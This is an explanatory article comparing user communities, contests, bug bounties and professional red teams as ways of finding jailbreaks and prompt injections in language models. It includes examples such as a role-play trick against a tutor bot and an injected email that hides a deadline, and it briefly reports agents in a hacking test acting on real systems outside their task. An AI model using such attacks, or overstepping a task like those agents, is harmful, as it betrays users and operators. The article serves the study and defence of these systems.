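# How user communities and professional red teams search for exploits in AI models

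## How exploits in language models are searched for, and by whom

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop them from helping with tasks such as building weapons and breaking into computers. An exploit is any input or procedure that makes a model do what its developer or operator meant to prevent. Two main groups search for exploits. User communities share them on forums, chat servers or websites without a common plan. Red teams are people appointed and briefed by a developer, a government or another client to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Public contests and bug bounties combine features of both.

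The search for exploits has no natural end. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a notice from Claude's maker, Anthropic, it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. Developers can still influence how much effort an exploit takes, how much it lets an attacker do, and whether they learn of it before someone with bad intentions does.

### The layers of protection

A deployed model usually has several safeguards, none of them reliable alone. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Another is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built. One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each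 token (a word or piece of a word) estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. In an automated test on attacks held back from training, the model with classifiers refused over 95%, compared with 14% for the model without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%.

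Developers monitor past use for patterns of misuse and can ban the accounts responsible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists such bans among the common safeguards.

The threshold a developer sets for its classifier affects how useful an exploit is. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer around the ones that most concern it, so a user can get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous.

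### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is an exploit in which the user gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a trivial example, an operator tells an AI homework tutor to offer hints but never finished answers. A pupil asks for the answer and gets a hint. The pupil then asks for a scene in a play where a teacher reads out the solution, and the tutor writes the solution into the scene.

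A trick that works in algebra, chemistry and history alike may be a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks rather than yielding one answer. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice attempting something like a chemical weapon would need help at many steps and could not check the answers. Organisers test for universality with a fixed list of questions, so it is a matter of degree that depends partly on the length of the list. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions and required at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later study of the same kind of defence, used eight questions and the same threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that would clear five questions from a fresh chat.

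In an indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads make it act against its user. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. A marketing email in the inbox contains text telling the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user sees a tidy summary and misses the deadline.

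Models vary a good deal in how well they withstand jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, in work covering models released up to October 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system using a weakness that was already public, while another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI reported a sharper split in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

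### Trying again

Most searchers cannot see inside the model or its classifiers, so they try an input, read the reply, change the input and try again. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, entrants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the replies, submitted only 67,634 for judging.

Whether an exploit works also depends partly on chance. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The model can therefore refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, at various temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a different decision on at least one run. The models were small, and some of the apparent changes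 in decision came from the AI judge that labelled the replies, so the percentages may not apply to current flagship models. In the one model Larsen examined closely, decisions were least stable for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where it is least clear what counts as harm.

Suppose an input succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is then

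$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in ninety tries about 60% of the time. They also sent each of 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, a hundred times. For half of the requests, a fairly demanding AI judge counted the reply picked from the hundred as a success.

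Simply repeating an attempt is therefore a way of attacking a model, and a single trial is poor evidence of whether an exploit works. A user who copies an exploit from a forum and tries it once may discard something that works one time in five, while another gets lucky and posts a screenshot of something that almost never works. Some organisers guard against such lucky results. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2024) reported that contestants at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The public bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time.

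### Four ways of organising the search

In a public contest, an organiser sets targets and prizes, and anyone may attack. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Contests and bounties compare with communities and red teams roughly as follows.

| | User community | Public contest | Bug bounty | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | Each user | The organiser, often with sponsors | The developer | The client |
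| Who sees the results | Anyone who reads the forum | The organiser and sponsors; the public sees a part | The developer, often under a secrecy agreement | The client, who decides what to publish |
| Who gets paid | Usually nobody | Prizewinners | People whose reports qualify | The team, for its time |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely | Days or weeks | Months, or with no end date | As long as the brief allows |
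| Before or after release | After | Usually after | Either | Either |

Members of a user community choose their own goals. Someone who wants a model to swear tries to make it swear, a result that OpenAI explicitly does not pay for. Because members need access to the product, their search normally starts on release day, and it continues as long as anyone is interested.

The term "red team" comes from the American armed forces, which used it in the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet side, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). In the six exercises on AI models that the paper examined, subject experts generally had fewer limits on time than crowdworkers and sometimes got versions of a model without its guardrails. The organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six. The term has since spread. At DEF CON,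 CSET found people using "AI red-teaming" for almost any testing by prompt, whoever does it, so a contest open to anyone may be called red-teaming even if nobody appointed a team.

Bounty programmes differ in what they cover and in whether they test models before or after release. OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks and refers them to private campaigns. One of these, for biological risks, became a continuing programme in July, when OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they attack models that are already on sale. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system the company had not yet released.

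Contests and bounties are hybrids, in which a central organiser sets the targets, rules and pay, and scattered searchers choose the methods. Their logs are orderly but don't show what users do when left alone, because the prize draws people to problems they might never have picked. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000, on 41 scenarios that the organisers had designed with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The entrants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find that out first, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-step attacks of this kind.

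Secrecy restricts copying in red-teaming contests, so their results are also weak evidence of how well forum users do when they copy and alter one another's exploits. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and British and American government institutes received the full data. The public received only 95 attacks on one open model, all of which had failed against the closed models. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, also hosts private rounds for vetted participants under non-disclosure agreements (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

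### What a success rate measures

Dziemian and colleagues report that attackers succeeded at least once against each of the thirteen models in the contest. The attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model can have a lower attack success rate than another and still fail on more tasks. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts at each of ten forbidden tasks on two models. Against model A, two attempts succeed on each task, so the success rate is 2% and all ten tasks are broken. Against model B, every attempt succeeds on one task and none succeeds on the other nine, so the rate is 10% but only one task is broken. Model A looks five times as safe by success rate alone, but an attacker who needs each task to work only once would much prefer to attack it.

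*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attack attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. On a selected subset of the contest's material, however, attackers achieved nearly every target on most models within ten queries.

Success rates also depend on the denominator. The 8,648 successes in the prompt injection contest were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that entrants submitted for judging. Many researchers instead measure the share of *goals* that attackers reached at least once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported 89% for its own method, which had 392 chances per goal, and 31% for a rival that had one. When they sent a Llama 2 model each undisguised request fifty times at a high temperature, they reached 83%, close to the 88% that another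 study, using a different judge, had reported for its best jailbreak.

A person or program then has to decide what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% of the time when an AI judge had to find the answer specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. A success rate depends on the model, the goals, the number of tries and the judge, so rates can be compared only when the goals, number of tries and judge match.

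Transfer, one of two measures that supplement the rate, is how well an exploit works on a model or task other than the one it was made for. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families, whereas the 95 published attacks worked on one model and on no closed models. When transfer is high, an exploit found in one product is likely to work on others, so their makers have reason to test for it.

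Coverage is the share of a system's distinct weaknesses, weighted or not by severity, that a search has found. The 20 successes against model A might all rest on a single weakness, in which case the search succeeded on every task but found only one thing to repair. Coverage is also the hardest of these quantities to measure, because nobody has a full list of a model's weaknesses. Many successes can even be a sign of poor coverage. Feffer and colleagues note that crowdworkers under time pressure kept returning to areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, and harder areas may have gone untested.

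For anyone deciding how to test a model, the relevant measure is the share of exploits a search finds, weighted by severity. One question is whether a crowd of users following their own interests or a team with a brief does better on this measure. Another is whether any theory predicts how the crowd's search unfolds. Theories of cultural evolution suggest that users might improve exploits over time by copying and tinkering. Alternatively, users might follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, which economists call an information cascade.

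## The case for open crowds of users

The usual argument for letting a crowd look for flaws comes from ordinary software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built over the internet, worked so well, and tested the explanation by running a smaller project, an email program called fetchmail. Most commercial developers followed what Raymond called the cathedral model, in which a few people studied the code for months before release because they thought bugs were hard to find. Linux followed the bazaar model, in which developers release new versions early and often and let many users run into the bugs.

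Raymond's summary was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued more fully that almost any problem will soon make sense to someone if enough people test and work on the code. So a bug can baffle nearly everyone and still count as shallow, as long as one person looking at it recognises it.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes how software companies that moved to continuous releases in the mid-2000s tested less before launch and relied more on users and outsiders to report weaknesses. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying for such reports through bug bounties.

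Linux is an imperfect analogy for language models. Linux users could read the source code, whereas most people who attack a chatbot see only its replies. A governance expert whom Singh and colleagues interviewed said the comparison with cybersecurity "completely falls flat" because developers cannot issue a definitive patch for a model. Raymond's law may therefore hold better for finding exploits than for fixing them.

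### Diversity against ability

Raymond's argument is mostly about numbers. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that it also helps if the searchers differ from one another. In their model, each solver starts from some possible answer and improves it by a fixed method until the method gets no further. The next solver takes over from there, and the group stops when none of its members can improve the answer. Hong and Page proved that a random team will beat a team of the best individual performers under these conditions:

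1. No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
2. Wherever a solver gets stuck short of the best answer, somebody in the population can improve on it.
3. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
4. Both teams come from a very large random pool, in which every kind of solver had a chance of being included. The teams are large too, though much smaller than the pool.

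The proof assumes that the population contains a limited number of methods, so a large enough pool includes many copies of the single best solver. The team of top performers then consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team contains every method, so someone can always improve on the group's current answer until it reaches the best one. In the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Page explained less formally that the best solvers tend to think about a problem in similar ways, so they add little to one another.

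The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called this a misuse of mathematics. She argued that, without its technical language, the theorem is just the trivial claim that a team with every method available does better than many copies of one method that sometimes fails. Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which random teams won, but Thompson objected that it had nothing to do with the theorem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, reaches a milder conclusion that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

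The second condition is the doubtful one for exploits. A crowd may contain nobody who can get past a particular safety classifier, or nobody who knows enough virology to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. Hong and Page's simulation also assigned values to answers at random, so experience with one part of the problem didn't help with another. Attackers of language models seem to benefit from experience. In the prompt injection contest described earlier, some strategies worked across many scenarios, so a person who had mastered one had a head start on other tasks. An able red team would therefore have an advantage that the simulation leaves out.

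### How much independence is worth

A crowd of weak searchers can be more likely to find a flaw than a few strong ones. Suppose each of $n$ people has a chance $p$ of finding a certain flaw in a model. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for repeated attempts by one attacker. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

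| Searchers | Chance for each | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 professional testers | 1% | 26% |
| 2,000 users, all independent | 0.2% | 98% |
| 2,000 users, equivalent to 151 independent ones | 0.2% | 26% |
| 2,000 users, equivalent to 50 independent ones | 0.2% | 10% |

Each user in the second row is one-fifth as likely to succeed as a professional, yet the crowd almost always finds the flaw. In the last row, users form 50 clusters of 40, and everyone in a cluster tries the same exploit from the same post, so each cluster counts as roughly one searcher. The crowd then does worse than the thirty professionals and would need about 151 independent searchers to match them. Professionals can lose independence too. If shared training makes thirty testers count as only ten, they also have about a 10% chance of finding the flaw.

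The users need not be equally good at finding flaws. If 100 of the 2,000 each have a 4% chance and the other 1,900 have none, the average is still 0.2% and the crowd still succeeds 98% of the time. An open crowd can include many people who will never find a given flaw, and nobody has to know in advance who the useful hundred are, whereas a client hiring a red team has to choose its testers beforehand.

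This calculation fits Raymond's argument better than Hong and Page's. In *Making the Difference*, Page writes that the benefits of diversity in problem solving come from combining tools, which lets a group do things that none of its members could do alone. He says they do not come from "portfolio effects", the advantage of holding many separate chances, as in the table. To combine tools, people have to share unfinished work.

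Sharing an exploit leaves the crowd with fewer independent attempts if readers merely repeat it. But if a reader with different skills changes it and gets further, the crowd gains something that isolated searchers would have missed. The record of shared jailbreaks may show how often that happens.

### Who the users are

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people who posted most about these attacks and asked each for further names. Some participants worked on professional red teams. Others were students, software engineers or academics, and job titles included artist, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm".

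Most attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it or were curious. One described unintentionally falling into "a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two. Several were worried about what the technology might do, and one wanted to show that OpenAI's control over its models would fail against a clever opponent. Some also liked the attention on social media or hoped somebody would hire them. Those who weren't professionals usually spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

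The 28 people Inie and colleagues studied had no agreed name for attacking models. "Prompt engineering" was the most common term, but they also offered "alchemy", "scrying" and "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues sorted their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including role play, fiction, gradual escalation and encoded text. Such a wide range from 28 people gives some support to the claim that a crowd uses different methods. The same paper cites a study of 92 participants in which people without technical training also jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to do better.

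Members of professional red teams learned from the hobbyists. One told the interviewers that the team had used an academic framework to attack its first system. For later systems, the team started over and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months. Developers also used the collections of jailbreaks that a few prolific users maintained.

The participants freely adapted one another's ideas. One compared the process to improvised theatre, with people in group chats playing variations on the same idea, and guessed that the whole scene consisted of about a dozen active people on Twitter. If so, far fewer people search for exploits than read the forums, and a crowd of 2,000 may have far fewer independent searchers than members, even before anyone copies anything.

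Inie and colleagues set out to describe the activity, so they did not compare the users' success with a red team's. They recruited the most visible people in a new hobby, so we learn little about the typical forum member. Nearly all the participants were men; of twelve people the researchers approached who were not men, four agreed to talk. The participants said they meant no harm, but the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes.

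### Noticing, sharing and testing

Users were finding faults in automated systems before chatbots became popular. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which people discovered harmful behaviour during ordinary use of a product. In an algorithm audit, researchers usually send a system many inputs and infer from the outputs how it behaves. Users in an everyday audit do something similar without a plan. Shen and colleagues argue that these users can find problems that centrally organised audits miss, even if they don't understand the algorithm.

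When someone posts a suspected flaw publicly, other users can suggest what to vary and help turn the suspicion into a crude experiment. In September 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted examples, and others made test images, swapping the positions of the faces or changing details of the clothes to rule out other explanations. Twitter's own analysis the following year found a slight bias in the same direction, and the company largely gave up automatic cropping.

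*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that users in the cases Shen and colleagues reviewed came together on a wide range of platforms, forming and testing hypotheses about bias. Sharing helped here because the people who joined in both repeated the test and varied it.

These cases show that users can find faults that experts have missed. How often they do is unknown, because researchers hear about the suspicions that spread but seldom about those that nobody followed up. The cases also involve faults that people encounter in daily life. A user may well come across a biased photo crop, but is much less likely to come across a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons.

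### Inviting the public in

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people, both specialists and members of the public, and observed three events: the 2023 DEF CON red-teaming contest, a test of chatbots' answers about elections, and a workshop in Tulsa, Oklahoma, for the city's historically Black Greenwood District.

Several of the specialists thought that people like themselves were the wrong testers for some purposes. An expert in auditing algorithms said that hackers are the right people to imitate hackers, but that anyone can use a chatbot, so ordinary users are better for predicting how the public will use it. Another specialist said that testers before launch try as many things as possible rather than using the model in daily life, so they cannot learn which failures people will actually encounter.

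Members of the public also knew things that the specialists did not. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about the small Indian town she came from and got a generic answer. In Tulsa, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. A security team would probably not have looked for these failures. But they are not exploits, because the models did nothing that their developers had tried to prevent. Much of the evidence for what the public adds consists of failures like these.

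Singh and colleagues concede that public events may not fully meet security professionals' need to find new ways that models fail, and they put more weight on what participants learn about AI. They cite Anthropic's experience that these exercises reveal general types of harm rather than detailed accounts of the most serious threats. One interviewee complained that organisers picked people "off the street" and asked why anybody should trust their results.

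How organisers run an event can also narrow the search. The DEF CON contest gave participants 21 categories of harm to look for. A practitioner who liked such lists still said people fall back on them even when told to look elsewhere. If everyone works from one list, organisers lose some of the variety they wanted from a crowd. A participant in Tulsa compared the event to giving caviar to a baby and thought it asked too much of beginners.

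All this evidence concerns newcomers at organised events. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed had chosen their own targets and often had months of practice, so the disappointing results at public events may not apply to them.

### Amusement, duplication and poor records

Participants in the interview study made a game of getting models to recommend cannibalism, explain how to raise the dead or plan to turn the world into paper clips. Critics of crowds complain that users chase whatever amuses them. One participant replied that developers' ability to stop a model from doing something matters, even if it hardly matters whether an AI says racist things. On this view, a silly exploit is still informative because the same method may work on a dangerous request. Users who enjoy the search also spend many hours on it that no client would pay for.

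The reply works only where silly and dangerous requests have the same protection. A developer may rely on refusal training alone to prevent swearing but add a classifier for questions about pathogens. An exploit that produces swearing doesn't show whether the classifier can be bypassed. A crowd can spend thousands of hours on the weaker barrier, and it may find many exploits while leaving the most severe risks poorly tested.

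Duplicated attempts still provide useful information. Success depends partly on chance, so when fifty people try the same exploit, they learn roughly how reliable it is. Developers also keep changing their models, and users who retry old exploits discover which ones still work. Inie and colleagues found that techniques that worked one week often failed later. But repeating known exploits doesn't uncover new weaknesses, and it leaves users less time to explore.

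Poor record-keeping is the hardest objection to answer. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for recording what they tried, and many thought they should have one. One described "a jumbled mess" of notes. The community's knowledge consisted largely of screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit and private chat groups, although a few people collected and annotated examples.

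Defenders of crowds can point out that professional records are often no use to outsiders either. Singh and colleagues report that contracted red-teamers sometimes chose not to raise a safety problem with the company that hired them, because their confidentiality agreements might have stopped them from writing about it publicly. By contrast, anyone can see a screenshot posted on Reddit, including people who want to misuse it.

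Users post the attempts that worked but rarely the ones that failed. Without the failures, nobody can tell whether an exploit succeeds half the time or once in a hundred tries, or which parts of a model the crowd has searched without finding anything.

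## The case for professional red teams

Unlike forum users, a red team can start months before release, test versions of the model that the public never gets, and consult the engineers who built the safeguards. If the team finds a weakness that early, the developer can fix it before anyone uses it to do harm.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers unusually deep access. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, first on prototypes and then through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also turned off bans for suspicious accounts so the testers could keep trying.

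Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic let the government testers see the scores that its safety classifiers gave each attempt. An ordinary attacker learns only that a classifier blocked a request. A tester who sees a blocked request's score drop from, say, 0.95 to 0.80 knows that the last change helped and can continue in the same direction. The testers also had an unprotected model, whose full answers let them judge how much a jailbreak had recovered.

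The British institute's work for OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. The institute then attacked the repaired version. By the end, a universal jailbreak of the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing it. OpenAI concluded that it would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

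CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows what a mixed team can do. The team found two conventional software flaws and at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with a form of indirect prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product before launch but attacked the released version, so customers already had the product when the fix came.

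Someone who knew only about software flaws, or only about prompts, might have given up on this attack. Page describes this kind of gain from combining tools.

### Expert judgement and dull work

A fluent answer about a pathogen may be wrong or omit an essential step, and most forum users could not tell. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team uses language models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but brings in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it finds the models less reliable.

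Specialists also have to decide which questions are dangerous. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested one of OpenAI's models before release with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biological questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk questions and answered 99% of the harmless ones correctly. The best models on this test refuse over 90% of the high-risk questions, using safeguards inside and around the model.

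Professionals are also paid to do work that nobody would do for fun. Microsoft's team examined a video-processing product and found that it used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach the company's internal systems. In another operation, the team checked an image generator for gender bias by requesting scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss. It ran each request fifty times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Finding an exploit that works only some of the time takes the same patience.

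### How OpenAI runs a campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises testing by outsiders. The company's staff first decide what to test, considering early test results, earlier problems with its policies, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, each area they choose comes with a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how.

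Developers choose testers who have expertise in the areas they want tested. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew about natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias. Testers can propose further areas once they start.

The next decision is which version of the system they get.

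| Version | Main use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Shows what the model is capable of | Hard to use, and unlike the product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Tests whether the model refuses | Still safer or less safe than the product will be |
| Unreleased model with safeguards inside and around it | Tests the classifiers and other outer layers | May lack account bans and other enforcement |
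| Released product | Tests everything that users will meet | Users already have access |

Testers receive instructions that describe the model, its safeguards and the priorities. When OpenAI wants to discover unfamiliar risks, it tells them to explore as they like. For a narrower test, it may specify the threat and the format of the results. A programming interface lets testers send many inputs automatically, while the consumer product shows them what users will see. OpenAI also has a tool that displays several replies side by side.

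Each tester records the input and the reply, puts the problem in a category, rates its severity and explains the rating. Staff then compare the records with OpenAI's policies. Sometimes no policy covers what a tester reported, and the company has to decide what the model should have done. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode, for example, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a safeguard against this and a test to detect it.

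Finally, OpenAI turns some of the results into tests that it can easily run again. With DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the safeguards against sexual images, misinformation and pictures of self-harm. The company had GPT-4 write many inputs similar to theirs, then used a separate GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused the requests or rewrote them safely. A few hours of testers' work can thus be reused to check later models. The forum users whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had scattered screenshots but no comparable set of repeatable tests.

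### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm a product could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. This keeps testers from wasting time on attacks that cannot work, such as sending encoded prompts to a small model that cannot read encoded text.

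Academic researchers often attack a model by computing an input from its parameters. Microsoft's team found that simple handmade methods often work as well or better, and it prioritizes them because real attackers are more likely to use them. The team also noticed that handmade jailbreaks circulate on forums far more than computed ones, which gives professional teams good reason to read what amateurs post.

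The team looks for weaknesses in the whole product as well as the model. It tested a model that accepts both text and pictures, and found it much easier to jailbreak through pictures than through text. In a different operation, it chained several injected instructions to extract private user data from an application. A test of the model alone would probably have missed the second problem, since the harm came from what the application allowed the model to do.

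Some operations explore dangers that have no standard test. To see whether a model could run scams, the team jailbroke it and connected it to speech software so it could talk to a victim. The team has also posed as users who were grieving or talking about self-harm, and is working with psychologists and doctors on guidance for judging the model's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when innocent users like these get it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

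Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT to test models more broadly. It generates variations on an attack, sends them to the model and scores the replies. People still choose the targets and design the more complicated attacks.

### Testing in 2026

Automated searches have since become much larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 had used computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about eighty years, on a single A100 chip. Human experts and outside testers also searched, and the company planned to keep the automated search running after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, in September, OpenAI also retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked.

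More computing power doesn't automatically produce more varied attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers have tended to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that fail. To counter this, the company trained an attacking model with one reward for success and another for differing from its past attempts. Without the second reward, the model could score well most easily by repeating what already works.

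Testers have also become stricter about what counts as a find. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend agreeing on the criteria before testing starts and scoring the request separately from the reply. Many requests for hacking tools come from people defending a network, so refusing a legitimate one also counts as a failure. They want cyber experts to judge the programs a model builds as a coding agent. Their employer, Scale AI, sells services of this kind, but the problem is real, because how alarming code looks doesn't reliably show whether it would work in an attack.

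### How a red team misses things

When a list of threats is fixed in advance, people and money go to the dangers on it, and a danger nobody thought of gets no specialist and no category in the report form. OpenAI lets testers widen the list, and the discovery about GPT-4o's voice shows that open exploration can work. But Feffer and colleagues found that testers given vague instructions may spend their time on problems that have little to do with how people will use the model.

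Short deadlines give testers more reason to look for harmful outputs that are easy to produce. If one kind takes half an hour to produce and another takes forty hours, a tester with one eight-hour day can return with sixteen examples of the easy kind or, most likely, none of the hard kind. Most people would choose the easy kind, and the client might mistake the sixteen examples for thorough testing. Crowdworkers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Two developers, by contrast, mentioned six or seven months of red-teaming before release, so this problem applies much less to long expert campaigns.

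Testers with similar backgrounds are less independent of one another, and they may also share a language. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. All four languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result may not hold for languages with less text, and that what counts as harmful also differs between cultures.

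Confidentiality hides results from people who could build on them. Ahmad and colleagues defend it, rightly noting that publishing a new jailbreak can help attackers. But if one company's testers keep a weakness secret, another company may leave the same weakness in its own model. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Feffer and colleagues analysed comments to the American standards agency NIST in which Google argued that many vulnerabilities need not be published unless users have to act or somebody has exploited them maliciously.

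Test conditions can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. With account bans switched off, the British institute found failures that an outsider would have struggled to reach, so its results may overstate the danger. Tests can also understate it, because developers keep changing their products after testing ends. Realistic tests also carry risks. The institute gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, since a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside the task. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work, which made the tests safer but less like a real attack.

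The sponsor usually picks the testers, sets the scope and decides what to publish. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team, because of its conflicting interests, may never recommend stopping a release, while outsiders might recommend it but cannot make the company listen. Government testers cannot make companies listen either. The New York Times reports that the British institute broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips from it, but that the institute has no regulatory power and companies do not tell it how they train their models. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives testers an unfair advantage in research or business. Early access could also make testers reluctant to annoy the company that invites them.

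### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may red-team effectively behind closed doors, but they object to red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries. In their view, using it this way "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

One review covered six red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON contest and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. All six revealed problems, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Developers often gave no details of how they fixed the problems, and none disclosed the full cost. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks from its work on Claude 1, but the public did not get the full set of attacks from any other exercise.

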